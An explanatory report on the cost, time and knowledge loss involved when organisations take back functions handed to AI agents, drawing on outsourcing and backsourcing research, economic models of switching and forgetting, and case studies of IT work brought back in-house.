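# How Hard It Is for Organisations to Take Back Functions Handed to AI Agents

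## What taking a function back involves

A function is an ongoing part of an organisation's work with its own inputs, outputs and standards, such as payroll, customer support or insurance claims. Paying one invoice is a task, while accounts payable is the function that pays all of them to a standard an auditor can check. Companies and governments have handed functions to outside suppliers for decades. Some now hand them to AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out work of many steps by themselves, while people check some of the steps or none. Both are handovers. A return is when the organisation's own staff take the function up again. How hard a return is depends on what it costs, how long it takes and how much of the old know-how has been lost by the time anyone needs it.

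Suppose an insurer has a claims team of 40 people who take the first report from the policyholder, check what the policy covers, estimate the loss, negotiate with repairers and lawyers, refer suspicious cases to investigators, and pay claims. The insurer hands this work to AI agents, and most of the team leave or move to other departments. A few remain as retained staff, employees who know the function and handle the cases the agents pass up to them. Two years later, the insurer wants people to do the work again, perhaps because the price of the agents has tripled or a regulator objects. Can it make that change, and how much would it cost?

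The example is only slightly ahead of products already on sale. In September 2026 the software company CLARA Analytics launched what it calls "an end-to-end AI workforce" for complex casualty and workers' compensation claims, according to Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026). Large firms are also adopting agents quickly. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) found that 40% of respondents to McKinsey's survey from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year before. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

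Organisations still seem to replace whole teams with agents only rarely. In a survey by Genpact, a company that sells AI agent services, 79% of respondents had agents in live use but only 20% used them broadly and consistently across functions (EconoTimes, *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking*). Between November 2025 and February 2026, the US Census Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 2.0% said it had fallen and 95.7% said it had not changed. These answers do not rule out handovers, because they are now most of a year old and a firm can hand over a function while finding its staff other jobs.

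Some firms are also growing more cautious. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes two VentureBeat surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July, 75% allowed some changes to live systems without human review or were building towards it within a year. In August the figure was 56%. A 19-point drop in a month is suspiciously large, and part of it may come from a change in who answered.

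### Return, switching and stopping

People use the word "reversal" for three different events. The first is a return, in which the insurer's own staff handle claims again. The second is a switch of supplier, in which the insurer replaces one vendor's agents with another's or changes the underlying AI model. The third is stopping the work, for example by selling the motor business or no longer inspecting small losses.

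Only a return tests whether the insurer can do without agents. A successful switch shows that it can do without one particular vendor, but the 40 desks are still empty, and if the new agents turn out to share the old ones' weakness, the insurer is no better placed than before. Stopping the work shows even less, since nobody has to do it. Yet a company that has switched or stopped can truthfully announce that it has abandoned its AI claims system. A count of cancelled AI projects can therefore include switches and stops, and treating them all as returns makes returning look easier than it is.

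Some cases are borderline. If the insurer moves its claims from AI agents to an outside call centre with human staff, it has only switched suppliers, because the people doing the work are not its own. The switch shows that claims handlers are still available, but not whether this insurer could recruit, train and manage them. The insurer could also take back only part of the function, such as disputed injury claims, and leave cracked windscreens to the agents. This is still a return, but taking back the tenth of the work that a company never stopped understanding is much easier than taking back all of it.

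Writers on AI agents use "reversibility" in a narrower sense. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) use it to mean how far someone can undo the effects of a single task. An executed trade or a deleted database, for example, is harder to undo than a drafted email. Being able to undo tasks doesn't ensure that an organisation can take back the function. The insurer might be able to correct every payment its agents make and still employ nobody who can assess a claim. The paper's account of delegation fits a handover better, because it includes transferring authority and responsibility as well as splitting up work. An organisation taking a function back therefore has to take back decisions as well as labour, so someone on the staff must again have the authority and the confidence to refuse a large claim.

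### What a function is made of

A claims team is more than 40 salaries, and a handover affects its parts in different ways.

| Part of the function | In the claims team | What a handover does to it |
|---|---|---|
| People | Handlers, supervisors, trainees | Most leave or change jobs, and the insurer stops training juniors |
| Tacit knowledge | Knowing which garage pads its bills, or when a story does not add up | Leaves with the people and fades in those who stay |
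| Documents | Manuals, decision guides, case notes | Age, as instructions written for agents take their place |
| Systems and data | Claims software, records, access rights | Change to suit the agents, and screens for human handlers may disappear |
| Contracts | Terms with repairers, law firms and software vendors | Old licences lapse, and obligations to the agents' vendor begin |
| Links to other departments | Habits of working with underwriting, fraud, legal and finance | Colleagues send their questions and data to the agents instead |

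An insurer can buy some of this back, including software licences, desks and even experienced handlers. Tacit knowledge, which people have gained from experience and not written down, is harder to recover because the insurer cannot order it and may not know that it has gone. In *Information Systems Backsourcing*, a review of research on companies that took IT work back from suppliers, von Bary and Westner (2018) count knowledge transfer among the conditions of success and note that particular employees hold part of that knowledge. A company therefore has to identify those employees and keep or hire them. Some of the researchers they review argue that the transfer must also include the business processes around the work and background knowledge of how the company is organised. This is the last row of the table, and an insurer listing what to recover could easily miss it.

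Keeping a few experienced staff helps, but less than one might expect from their job titles. The three or four people who supervise the insurer's agents see the exceptions but no longer handle the ordinary claims from which handlers learn to recognise an exception. This puts them at risk of skill erosion, the loss of ability in people who no longer practise a task. In the first months of a return, the insurer will also want them to answer questions from a new team of 40 while handling difficult claims, and three experts are too few to do both.

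The function may also have grown since the handover. Hippo, a home insurer, designed an AI claims workflow to let its current staff handle 30 to 35% more claims, according to Beinsure's *Home insurtech Hippo launches AI claims workflow to support 35% more volume* (2026). Hippo kept its staff, so it did not fully hand over the function. But if claims at the insurer in the example grew by the same proportion while agents handled them, a human team working at the old pace would need 52 to 54 people, and rehiring the original 40 would leave it about a quarter short.

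### Four measures of difficulty

One-off cost is the money spent on the return itself. It covers recruitment, training, termination fees, software changes and parallel running, a period in which the old and new arrangements do the same work side by side. It excludes any difference in running costs afterwards, because that difference would exist even if the return were free. Forty salaries may well exceed the agents' fees every year from then on, and that may decide whether the insurer wants the function back at all.

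Research on outsourcing more often uses a wider term, switching costs, which covers the money, time, risk and relearning involved in leaving an arrangement. One study in the review by von Bary and Westner distinguishes eight kinds, including sunk investment, the cost of transferring information and setting up, and uncertainty about future operations. Adding all of these together helps explain why companies stay with a supplier they dislike. The total is less useful for comparing cases where a function is taken back, because a slow, cheap case and a quick, expensive one can have the same total.

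The time a return takes is measured from management's decision to take the function back until the organisation's own staff have met the old standard for some months without the agents' help. The easiest date to find in any account of a return is the day responsibility formally changes hands, but a team can be responsible for claims long before it handles them well.

Loss of performance during the transition includes delays, errors, complaints and backlog. Both its depth and its length matter, and a shallow loss can last a long time. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a month and its new team closes only 800 a month for the first six months. The backlog reaches 1,200. If the team then improves to 1,100 a month, it still needs another year to clear the backlog. The research that von Bary and Westner collect sets a strict standard, under which a transition succeeds only if daily operations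 continue without interruption. One suggestion in that research is to run backup systems while the main ones are being moved.

These three measures trade off against one another. Another three months of parallel running cost more and delay the finish, but they reduce the backlog and give new staff a working system to learn from. An exit plan is a written and preferably tested plan for ending an arrangement while keeping the service going. It lets an organisation settle many of these trade-offs before it is under time pressure.

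Permanent losses are the hardest to measure, because nobody keeps a list of what has been forgotten. Indirect signs include former employees who decline to come back, checks that the old team made and the new one does not, and customers who left during the backlog. Von Bary and Westner cite work which argues that, once a company has lost enough internal knowledge, the effort of closing the gap makes a return uneconomic. Such a company stays with its supplier and never appears in a study of returns. The recorded cases therefore come mostly from organisations that could still take their work back, and their costs are probably lower than those an organisation that has lost its knowledge would face.

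### Why outsourcing is the natural comparison

Few organisations have handed a whole function to AI agents, and fewer have had time to decide they want it back. Outsourcing has a much longer record, and taking back an outsourced function resembles what the insurer would face. When a company outsources an established function, most of the people who performed it leave too. A small group stays to manage the supplier, while the supplier gains the experience of doing the work. Von Bary and Westner report that companies in this position often concentrate on managing the relationship and neglect their own capacity to absorb what the supplier knows. An insurer that concentrates on monitoring its agents can make the same mistake. The comparison has limits, most obviously that an AI agent has no employees for the insurer to hire.

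The record also contains less evidence than its length suggests. von Bary and Westner searched for peer-reviewed work from 1997 to 2017 and found 31 relevant publications on information systems. Eight drew on press reports, seven on surveys, seven on case studies and five on interviews. Most of the research is about why companies took work back rather than what it cost them.

Backsourcing means taking work back from an outside supplier. Von Bary and Westner define it as a change of ownership in which activities, assets or personnel that a company had outsourced return to its own control and operation. The work does not have to move. If a supplier runs a bank's computers in the bank's own basement and the bank takes over the operation, that is backsourcing. If a manufacturer closes its own plant abroad and opens one at home, that is reshoring, not backsourcing, because the manufacturer owned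 the work throughout. Insourcing, strictly used, means that a company considered outside suppliers but kept the work, though some authors use the word for any work done in-house.

The definition sets no minimum amount. In early research on IT, a company counted as outsourcing only when more than 80% of its IT budget went to outside suppliers. But a company backsources as soon as it brings any outsourced work back in-house, so surveys of backsourcing may include some very small cases. The ownership test needs adjusting for AI agents. If an insurer runs agents on its own computers and under its own control, the claims function has never legally left the company, even though the people who handled claims have. For agents, a function therefore counts as taken back only when the organisation's own staff do the work again.

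## Economic models of handing work over and taking it back

The insurer could be paying its vendor more than a human team would cost, have the right to end the contract, and still lose money by ending it. Economists have explained this kind of inertia in several ways, mostly by studying factories and outsourcing contracts. Their models show what the cost of taking work back depends on and how it can rise while agents do the work, but they don't give a figure for it.

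### What ties a customer to a supplier

Transaction-cost economics starts from the observation that buying a service involves costs beyond its price. A company that buys claims handling, for example, also has to negotiate terms, monitor the vendor and enforce the contract. It should do the work itself if these costs plus the vendor's price exceed the cost of an in-house team. Von Bary and Westner list three features that affect the comparison: how uncertain the project is, how often the company needs the work, and how specific the assets are.

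An asset is specific to a relationship if it loses most of its value outside it. The insurer's laptops are not specific, because it can use them for other work, but the months of work its staff put into writing instructions for one vendor's agents and connecting those agents to the payment system are highly specific. Before signing, the insurer can choose among several vendors. Afterwards, its vendor can raise the price by nearly the cost of redoing that work elsewhere, and the insurer will still stay. A contract that anticipated every dispute could prevent this, but nobody can write one. Peukert traces the cost of changing vendors to this combination of incomplete contracts and relationship-specific investments in *Determinants and heterogeneity of switching costs in IT outsourcing*.

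Knowledge can be specific too. A handler's knowledge of local garages is worth more to this insurer than to one in another city, which helps explain why the insurer cannot simply buy it back.

The eight switching costs that von Bary and Westner cite come from *The strategic choice to continue outsourcing, switch vendors, or backsource* (Whitten, Chakrabarty and Wakefield, 2010). Five concern IT operations, two concern replacing personnel, and one is learning within the company. The table applies them to the insurer.

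| Type of cost | What it could mean for the insurer |
|---|---|
| Sunk investment | Money and effort already spent on the agents |
| Lost performance | Advantages it gives up, such as claims decisions at night |
| System upgrades | Claims software that people can work with again |
| Uncertainty | The risk that the new team does worse than the agents |
| Induction, retraining and performance | Training, and slow work until the team is up to speed |
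| Candidate search | Finding and interviewing handlers |
| IT and setup for new personnel | Equipment, accounts and access rights |
| Cognitive and behavioural learning | New habits for managers and other departments |

Most of these resemble the six types that Beatty, Mothersbaugh and Jones (2002) identified in studies of banks and hairdressers. But a company that backsources has to provide the service itself, whereas someone who leaves a bank only has to find another bank.

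Whitten and colleagues surveyed organisations that had continued outsourcing, switched vendors or brought the work back in-house (backsourced), and compared their average switching costs. When costs were high, organisations preferred continuing most and backsourcing least. The ranking of switching vendors depended on the type of cost. Comparing group averages doesn't prove that high costs kept anyone from leaving. Organisations that had already backsourced may also have remembered the costs differently from those that only imagined them. *Backsourcing of Software Development (2021)*, a review of published cases, does include some that fit the pattern. One company changed vendors instead of backsourcing partly because of high switching costs. In two other cases, the company had outsourced for so long that it no longer had the capacity to take the work back.

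The calculation that follows leaves out sunk investment because the insurer cannot recover that money whatever it does. Sunk investment is likely to affect the decision only if managers are reluctant to admit a loss.

### The gap between the two decisions

Taking a function back has a one-off cost, *R*, which has to be recovered within *T* years. If the agents cost *g* more per year than in-house work would, taking the function back saves *g* × *T* over that period, so it pays only if *g* is greater than *R*/*T*. If the insurer would spend 3 million dollars to take a function back and has a planning horizon of three years, the agents must cost at least 1 million dollars a year more than a human team for it to break even.

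The same reasoning applies to the original handover. Suppose that setting up the agents cost 0.6 million and that the human team cost 4 million a year. Spread over three years, the setup cost was 0.2 million a year, so the handover paid if the agents cost less than 3.8 million a year. A return pays only if they cost more than 5 million a year. Between those two figures, an insurer with a human team should keep its team and an insurer with agents should keep its agents, even if both have the same claims and the same prices.

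If the insurer's agents cost 1.5 million a year at first, tripling the price brings them to 4.5 million, half a million more than the old team cost. Switching back to people would save 1.5 million over three years, half of the 3 million it would cost, so the insurer would take six years to break even. If the insurer plans over three years, a vendor that understands this can charge almost 5 million a year before it has to worry about the insurer hiring people.

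Competition between vendors can keep the price well below that. If a rival offers the same service for 2 million a year and moving to it costs 0.6 million, the insurer should move once its current vendor charges more than 2.2 million. But a rival doesn't help if all vendors raise their prices together, or if a regulator requires people to make the decisions. In either case, the insurer faces the full *R*, however competitive the market for agents was.

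The threshold also moves with the assumptions:

- If the return takes a year and saves nothing until it is complete, only two years of savings remain and the threshold rises to 1.5 million a year.
- If the insurer discounts later savings at 8% a year, it rises from 1 million to about 1.16 million.
- If managers expect a much cheaper product within a year, *T* is one year and the threshold is 3 million.

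The last case may be common in a market that changes as fast as AI. A short planning horizon can be sensible, but it makes taking work back rare.

Risk belongs in *g* as well. If the agents add a 5% chance each year of a failure costing 20 million, the expected loss is 1 million a year, enough to reach the threshold even if agents and people cost the same to run. The expected loss is hard to estimate, and a finance department may well enter zero.

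### Waiting, and the price of a right to leave

So far *g* has been fixed, but the insurer doesn't know what agents will cost next year. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) models a firm whose selling price follows a random walk, so past prices don't help to predict the next change. The firm pays once to enter the market and again to leave it. An idle firm has an option to enter and an active firm has an option to leave, and using either option gives the firm the other.

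Dixit derived two trigger prices, one for entering a market and one for leaving it. A firm enters only when the price exceeds its variable cost plus the interest on the entry cost, and leaves only when the price is below its variable cost by more than the interest on the exit cost. Between the two triggers, the firm stays in or out of the market as before, an effect economists call hysteresis. Dixit found the effect significant even when the one-off costs were small.

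For the insurer, handing the work over corresponds to entry, and taking it back corresponds to exit. With no end date and no uncertainty, taking the work back would pay once the yearly gap exceeded the yearly interest on *R*, which is 0.24 million at 8%. Uncertainty raises that threshold because the insurer can learn more by waiting.

Suppose, for example, that the agents cost the insurer 1.2 million a year more than people would, that moving the work back to people costs 3 million, and that the insurer looks three years ahead without discounting. Moving it back now would save 3.6 million, a net gain of 0.6 million compared with never doing so. But suppose also that in a year the cost gap will either disappear or double to 2.4 million, with equal chances. The insurer could keep paying the extra 1.2 million for a year and move the work back only if the gap doubles. It would then save 4.8 million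 over the remaining two years, a net gain of 1.8 million. Since the chance of this is one in two, waiting has an expected gain of 0.9 million, compared with 0.6 million for moving the work back now.

Companies do behave this way. Dixit (1992) observed in *Investment and Hysteresis* that firms stay in business for long periods while absorbing operating losses. An insurer that overpays for its AI agents for a year or two isn't necessarily badly managed.

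The argument for waiting assumes that the exit will cost the same later, which is doubtful when the function's former staff are scattering. If *R* rises to 4 million during the year of waiting, the value of waiting falls from 0.9 to 0.4 million, and the insurer should go back now. The two choices are equal when *R* reaches 3.6 million, so in this example waiting stops being worthwhile if a year's loss of knowledge raises the cost of return by more than a fifth.

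A right to leave is also worth money. Suppose the vendor could guarantee, by keeping records in order and training the insurer's staff, that a return in a year's time would still cost 3 million. The insurer could then expect to gain 0.9 million by waiting, compared with 0.6 million by returning at once, so it should pay up to 0.3 million for the guarantee.

In *Should We Go Our Own Way?*, Benaroch, Dai and Kauffman (2010) used the mathematics of financial options to value the right to opt out of an IT contract. In their model, a client with volatile demand pays a vendor according to use, and can leave by changing vendors or doing the work itself. The level of demand at which the client should bring the work back in-house depends on how volatile demand is and how much the vendor charges. Usage fees rise with volume, while part of the cost of an in-house team is fixed, so the in-house team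 can become cheaper as the client grows. They also worked out how much a vendor can benefit from bearing the cost of the exit right. That could make sense for AI vendors whose customers hesitate to sign for fear of being trapped.

Such a clause can set what the insurer owes the vendor on leaving and require the vendor to hand over records, but it cannot ensure that experienced claims handlers will still be available.

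### How the knowledge goes

An organisation can lose the knowledge behind a function in three ways, at very different speeds. If it dismisses the staff at handover, it loses their knowledge at once. If it keeps some of them, it loses knowledge gradually as they leave, and the skills of even those who stay erode.

If 15% of the people who know the function leave each year, 85% remain after one year and 44% (0.85⁵) after five. A working team also loses people at this rate, but it hires replacements who learn from their colleagues. After a handover, the organisation stops replacing them. If those who stay also lose 10% of their skill each year, the share of knowledge left after *t* years is (0.85 × 0.90)ᵗ. Both rates are assumptions. The table adds the case in which the insurer keeps only four of its 40 handlers.

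| What happens to the team | At handover | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 move to other jobs in the company; 15% leave each year | 100% | 72% | 44% |
| The same, and those who stay lose 10% of their skill each year | 100% | 59% | 26% |
| Only four stay, with the same departures and skill loss | 10% | 6% | 3% |

Dismissal matters far more than the other two. Even with no skill erosion, an insurer that keeps four people starts with less than a quarter of what the first insurer still has after five years. A group this small could also disappear entirely. If each of the four independently has a 44% chance of still being there after five years, there is about a 10% chance that all four will have left.

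Headcount is a crude measure of knowledge. Four well-chosen experts may know most of what the 40 knew, because much of it overlapped, but they may not know how to do something that a dismissed colleague handled alone. The 10% for skill erosion also doesn't account for differences between kinds of work. Claims handling is closer to a procedure than to continuous control, such as riding a bicycle. In *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, a laboratory study, forgetting was considerable for procedures and possibly negligible for continuous control.

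Economists call the combined loss organisational forgetting and have tried to measure it. The best-documented case is the Lockheed L-1011 airliner. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, and Benkard obtained the labour hours for nearly every one for *Learning and Forgetting*. Hours fell steeply at first, and the 112th plane took about a sixth as much labour as the first. Hours later rose again, whereas in a simple learning curve they only fall.

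Benkard explained the rise by letting experience depreciate. Each month the firm keeps a fraction δ of its old experience and adds the planes it has just built:

experience this month = δ × experience last month + last month's output

The estimate of δ was 0.96, meaning that a firm loses 4% of its experience each month. Over a year, it loses about 39% (0.96¹² ≈ 0.61) unless new production replaces it. Lockheed's output ranged from four to 42 planes a year, and in slow years production no longer made up for the loss. A change of model added to the loss, because only about 70% of experience carried over to the new version.

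The effect on cost is smaller than the effect on experience. In Benkard's estimates, labour per plane varies with experience raised to the power −0.63. If production stopped entirely, the next plane would need about 36% more labour after one year and 85% more after two. Lockheed never stopped for that long, so these figures extrapolate beyond the data. They illustrate how an organisation could lose well over half of its experience and need somewhat less than twice the labour.

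This could happen at Lockheed even if no worker forgot anything. Benkard points out that a firm that lays workers off often cannot rehire the same people and has to train new ones. A union agreement made the problem worse by letting senior workers move into other jobs when staffing changed, so one opening could lead as many as ten people to change jobs.

Estimates for other industries vary widely. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) put the loss of knowledge in American wartime shipyards at 15 to 25% a month, according to a blog post, *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. At those rates, between 3 and 14% of the knowledge would remain after a year without production. Thompson (2007) used records from the National Archives, controlled for changes in the mix of ships, and found much lower rates that "may well be zero". The blog post gives Thompson's range as 3 to 6% a month, which would leave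 roughly half to two-thirds after a year. *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* reports rapid depreciation across 36 pizza stores in Pennsylvania.

The shipyard dispute is a reason to distrust any single rate of forgetting. Researchers infer knowledge from labour hours or unit costs, so a change in the product can look like forgetting. All the organisations studied also kept producing, whereas a company that hands over a function stops practising it. Benkard doubted that forgetting matters in every industry and suggested it may matter most where work is labour-intensive, individuals learn by doing, and turnover is high. Claims handling meets at least the first two conditions before a handover.

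### When a return stops paying

Lost knowledge can raise *R* until taking the work back is no longer economic. *Managing the knowledge supply chain* (Cha, Pingry and Thatcher, 2008) models this for companies that send part of their IT work to a foreign vendor. The model links a company's knowledge to its production costs and to the cost of coordinating with the vendor. The outcome depends on how much knowledge the company gets back from the vendor during the contract.

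With enough transfer, the company's own production costs may fall, and it saves money in both the short and the long term. With too little, a short project can still save a great deal, but a long one may bring substantial losses in its later stages. Because the early accounts look good, the company can notice the problem too late and may then be stuck in a bad agreement "without any recourse". Cha and colleagues find that the company can avoid this if the vendor learns so much from its larger scale that the client benefits from the vendor's knowledge.

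A simplified version with invented numbers shows where the point of no return comes from. Suppose a return costs the insurer 2 million for recruitment, software and parallel running, plus up to 4 million for relearning, in proportion to the knowledge lost. With three-quarters of the knowledge left, *R* is 3 million, as before. If the agents cost 1.5 million a year more than people, a return saves 4.5 million over three years, so it pays for itself only while at least 37.5% of the knowledge remains. If the insurer moved all its handlers to other jobs and loses knowledge at the rates in the table's second row, it falls below that level after about three years and eight months. If it kept only four handlers, it was already below that level on the first day.

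Taking work back can stop paying without becoming impossible. It would cost the insurer with four handlers 5.6 million, and would pay again if the agents became about 1.9 million a year more expensive than people. A large enough price gap would justify going back unless the missing knowledge cannot be bought or rebuilt, or customers would leave before the new team had learned the work.

AI agents could transfer knowledge better or worse than human vendors do. They can log every step, which gives the insurer more material than a call centre would. But someone at the insurer has to study those logs and practise on real claims, and after a handover nobody is assigned to do this.

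### When delegation makes more delegation attractive

In these models *R* rises because time passes, but delegation can also reinforce itself. Suppose agents score 85 on some measure of claims quality and human handlers score 80. The insurer delegates some claims, and the handlers lose five points a year for lack of practice. The agents' lead grows from five points to ten and then to 15, even though the agents haven't improved. The case for delegating the rest therefore looks stronger at each yearly review.

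This loop occurs only if skill depends on practice, delegated work does not teach people something equally useful, and managers compare present performance without counting how their choice affects future skill. It does not require bad faith. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) cites delegation models by Huang and Vishnoi in which everyone pursues the same goal, yet early choices still shape later abilities by changing who gets practice.

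Heydari's own framework separates what a manager can change quickly, such as who does which task, from what changes slowly, such as skill. An insurer can forbid delegation tomorrow, but its handlers will be no better at claims than they were today. A change of arrangement is worthwhile if

Δ + γ*L* > κ

where Δ is the immediate gain, *L* is the difference the change makes to future value, γ is a discount factor below one, and κ is the cost of changing. Suppose the insurer considers giving a tenth of its claims back to people. This would lose 0.2 million in the first year and cost 0.1 million to set up, but would preserve skill worth 0.4 million later. With γ at 0.9, the left side is −0.2 + 0.36, or 0.16 million, and the change is worth making. A manager who leaves out *L* compares −0.2 with 0.1 and rejects it. The next year the handlers are rustier, and the immediate loss from using them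 is larger.

The inequality is standard dynamic programming, as Heydari acknowledges, but *L* is hard to estimate. Estimating it requires assuming that the organisation will choose well later and that someone can predict how today's arrangement will change people's skills. A company may have no estimate of *L* even though it knows exactly what it pays its vendor.

Comparisons with human performance can also mislead. In one of Heydari's examples, people's scores fall from 90 to 85 when they work with AI and from 80 to 70 when they work without it. The apparent benefit of AI rises from 10 points to 15, although both scores are lower. An insurer that tests its agents against its own retained staff each year could mistake its staff's decline for progress by its vendor.

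Delegation can also raise skill. Heydari leaves the direction of change open, noting that people who do less of the work may become better at supervising it. In a simulation of a process with several specialised stages, human review is scarce and improves both the reviewers' expertise and the AI. Assigning reviewers according to how abilities had developed produced more net output than the best fixed schedule, and a simple priority rule kept essentially all of the gain. After a handover, people's skill can therefore grow if they examine difficult cases closely enough to learn from them, but there is little reason to expect this if they just approve what the agents propose. Skill gained through review only partly helps an organisation take the work back, since someone who has become good at spotting an agent's errors may still be slow at handling a claim from the first phone call to settlement.

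Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, applies similar reasoning to whole firms. AI produces plausible output, managers conclude that it has replaced the underlying ability, and they cut hiring. Problems then build up unnoticed, as checking takes more effort, tacit knowledge is lost and fewer juniors learn the work. Such a firm may "preserve throughput while losing recovery capacity". For example, it may process as many claims as before but have few people who could diagnose an unfamiliar failure. When this happens across many firms, the economy becomes more fragile.

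Rohde offers a conceptual argument without new data, and some of its evidence is dated. It relies on a trial by the research group METR in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI, but they used the tools of early 2025, which are far weaker than current agents. This weakens the claim that AI only appears to replace ability, but not the claim about recovery. Better agents pass fewer cases to people, so the remaining staff get less practice, and managers have less reason to keep them. Whether this leaves a firm fragile depends on whether other agents can repair the failures it will face. They may be able to repair a software fault, but they can't satisfy a regulator's order that people must decide claims.

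## Case studies of outsourced work brought back in-house

Learning what goes wrong when organisations bring outsourced work back in-house requires studying those that have tried it, although models can help explain why it might be expensive. Few of these organisations have let researchers write about the experience. Molléri, Lassenius and Jørgensen (2023), in *Backsourcing of IT with focus on software development*, searched the research literature and found 17 papers and 26 cases, six of them in software development.

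*Backsourcing of Software Development*, a 2021 preprint, reviews 17 papers covering 26 cases in which companies considered bringing outsourced software work back in-house. In two cases, the company changed suppliers instead. In the other 24, the company attempted the return. One attempt failed, but only eight of the papers reported outcomes.

The cases are also less varied than their number suggests. Seven come from one study and four from another, and three of the seven happened at the same bank. Most of the companies whose size is known are large, although one had only 40 employees. All the cases concern IT or work built around it. At least one relevant paper is missing from the 17. *Breaking the outsourcing path* (Law, 2018) examines how a telecommunications company took back its IT when it was locked into outsourcing.

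### The five parts of a return

Molléri and colleagues sorted what companies did into five parts, which often overlapped and came in different orders.

Change management means planning the return and explaining it to the rest of the company. A service company with about 10,000 employees compared the costs and benefits of doing each component of its outsourced IT in-house with those of outsourcing it again. Its managers then had to persuade top management and keep other departments informed as the plan changed.

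Managing relations with the supplier includes ending the old contract and agreeing what the supplier will do before it leaves. One software company depended on its supplier for an upcoming release, so it kept the contract running until its own team was ready.

Competence building is the recovery of knowledge, which both suppliers and an organisation's own employees may withhold. At a telecommunications company with 21,000 employees, the chief technology officer found that technical experts did not want to share what only they knew. The company ran workshops that brought the experts together with novices.

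A company also has to build up enough staff and equipment to do the work itself. A software firm with 260 to 270 employees moved developers onto the returning project one or two at a time so that each got training and support.

The remaining part is the transfer of ownership, when the company becomes responsible for the work again. Another software company started its new unit with one team and one product, then gave it more work. All three software companies moved the work from foreign suppliers to their own foreign subsidiaries.

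Companies differed over when to end the old contract. Leaving early gets a company out of a bad relationship sooner, but gives it less time to learn the work while the supplier's people are still there to answer questions.

### Leaving without an exit clause

Butler, Slack and Walton (2011), in *IS/IT Backsourcing*, studied a company with 150,000 employees that ended its IT outsourcing contract early. The company had handed over its IT services together with the staff who ran them, which left it with very little technical ability of its own. Costs then rose, managers doubted that they were getting value for money, and changes in the business made IT more important. The official reason for bringing IT back in-house was to save money, but Butler and colleagues raised the possibility that the chief executive simply thought the deal was bad.

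The contract had no exit terms, so the company spent two months negotiating terms for the return. It chose an exit date and kept to it, although the supplier asked for more time. Relations were poor enough that managers planned for a complete breakdown, in which case they would speed up the transfer of knowledge. They also hired a contract specialist to renegotiate agreements the supplier held with third parties.

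The company tried to bring back the staff it had transferred to the supplier, but the supplier wanted them too and took some of those with key skills off the project. The company offered incentives and set up a forum for the people who were to move. It interviewed experienced technicians to preserve their knowledge and hired temporary managers to replace senior ones it had lost. It also had to recruit on the open market, which added to the cost.

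Daily operations continued right after the knowledge transfer, which a director of operations attributed to hiring many of the supplier's staff. But new software development stopped because the company did not yet have people who could do it. A year after the transfer, the new unit was still not fully part of the company because their cultures differed.

The company could keep its existing systems running long before it could change them. An insurer that brought claims handling back in-house might likewise pay routine claims within weeks but take far longer to rewrite its rules for a new kind of policy.

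### Two returns with more preparation

*Understanding the process of backsourcing* (Kotlarsky and Bognar, 2012) describes two European companies under invented names. MediaCorp, a maker of CDs and DVDs with 8,000 employees, had a supplier host its business software and the database behind it. ITServCorp, an IT services company with 1,500 employees, had a supplier abroad develop a product. Both wanted more control, and MediaCorp also wanted lower costs.

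Both companies signed an agreement about the return early on and took charge of the move themselves, because they feared that relations with the supplier would break down. The fear was reasonable, since the outsourcing contracts did not oblige the suppliers to help transfer knowledge, and the suppliers' staff did not know whether they would keep their jobs. Both companies had trouble transferring the knowledge.

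MediaCorp bought the same hardware as its supplier and built its own version of the system, which it could test before relying on it. It brought in outside consultants for technical advice and hired people on short contracts to fill gaps. Even so, running the service took great effort from a highly motivated team. The company stayed on good terms with the supplier, which continued to provide other IT services. One of MediaCorp's managers advised others to get the systems in order before moving them.

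ITServCorp had an easier time because it already had a team that knew the product. It added some freelance specialists, and its maintenance costs fell because the old supplier could no longer charge for every job. The comparison suggests that retaining staff makes it much easier to bring work back in-house, but it is imperfect because hosting a system and developing a product are different kinds of work.

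### A return that failed

The one failure in the review was at a government agency that tried to take back the development and operation of its software to gain more control. The attempt failed even though a planning team drew up a timeline, ran a pilot and recorded the problems that came up. The team then organised the knowledge transfer around the stages of software development, from requirements and architecture to coding and testing.

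The agency planned more than was reported in most of the successful cases. But the parts of the software depended heavily on one another, which made them hard to learn separately, and the agency still needed the supplier for daily operations. Its staff did not learn enough in time, and the agency went back to the outsourcing agreement it had wanted to leave.

More time might have helped. The service company with 10,000 employees also began with a contract that gave it no way to bring the work back. It negotiated a twelve-month extension with exit terms and used the year to organise itself. One managing director still described the process as "very complex".

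### Why some knowledge comes back faster

Differences in planning don't fully explain why some returns are harder than others. In *Understanding knowledge re-integration in backsourcing*, Ejodame and Oshri examined the work itself in seven returns at five companies, using 14 interviews from 2013 and 2014. They started from the premise that the supplier usually knows more than the client by the time of a return. The supplier is also better practised at moving work, because suppliers regularly take over new clients' work, while a client rarely takes any back.

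Ejodame and Oshri classified each piece of work by the expertise it required and its interdependence with other departments. Expertise is generic if people can do the work by following instructions, and specific if they need to understand its professional context. Interdependence is high if people have to work closely with other departments, and low if they can mostly do the job alone. Companies rebuilt their knowledge differently in each of the four combinations.

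| Expertise | Interdependence | Work taken back | How staff rebuilt the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Low | A bank's processing of savings accounts; a chemical distributor's freight planning | Manuals, scripts and process charts |
| Generic | High | The bank's handling of dead customers' accounts | Finding out who knew what, and bringing them together |
| Specific | Low | The bank's checks for forged cheques | Doing the work and gaining experience |
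| Specific | High | Data centres at a drug company, an insurer and a carmaker | Working through problems with other departments |

Of these cases, freight planning was the easiest to bring back in-house. A supplier had managed it for five years for a distributor with 8,000 employees, which moved goods to and from more than 100 places in the UK. A transport team of five then took over the work. Staff already knew how to schedule and track freight, so they only had to learn the new software. This took one day of training, and one of them compared it to getting used to a new phone.

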